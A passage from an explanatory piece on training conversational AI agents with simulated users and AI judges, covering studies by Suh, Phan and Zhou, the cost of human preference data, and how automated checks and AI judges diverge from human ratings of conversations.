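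Suh and colleagues keep the two partly separate. A language model first summarises what each user was trying to achieve. This goal guides what the simulator writes and how the judges score the assistant, but it isn't shown to the assistant. However, the summary comes from the same conversation, so it can miss a wish that the user never expressed.

Phan and colleagues added better evidence about what users want by training their user simulator partly on data from people who had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator writes a private thought before each message. In eight test environments, agents trained with it scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The average rose to 31.1 when another model also turned the simulator's thoughts and replies into advice for the agent during training.

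The same model therefore produces both the user's behaviour and part of the judgement of the agent. If it wrongly portrays users as liking long answers, its simulated users will respond well to them, and the private thoughts it generates will be favourable too. Such a mistake could have gone unnoticed in the experiments, because all nine users in the final tests were also simulated.

### Where people still have to judge

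Many tasks don't need human labels because a program can check a mathematical answer, run tests on code or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Scarce labels are then no longer a reason to learn the dynamics separately, though developers may still want a simulator when real practice is slow, dangerous or impossible.

AI judges weaken the argument in a similar way, by replacing people's time with computing time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models. A small contract for human preference data can cost about $500,000. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI labels is used to train the latest models, so they can't easily tell how much the need for human labels still limits the leading companies. AI judges also depend to some extent on earlier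 human feedback, as the one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* did.

Neither substitute is a good measure of whether a conversation went well. The customer-service benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used checks whether the final database is correct, but the result of that check was largely unrelated to how people rated the interaction. AI judges gave scores that were too high. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, a realistic simulated user helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends on what the user thinks of the result.

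Human judgements of whole conversations are awkward to collect. A labeller who compares replies at every turn usually has to continue the conversation from the reply they prefer, so they supply both the label and the next transition. A simulated user could instead produce complete conversations for people to compare afterwards, much as MoP-RL shows people imagined rollouts. Neither Suh and colleagues nor Phan and colleagues trained an assistant this way.
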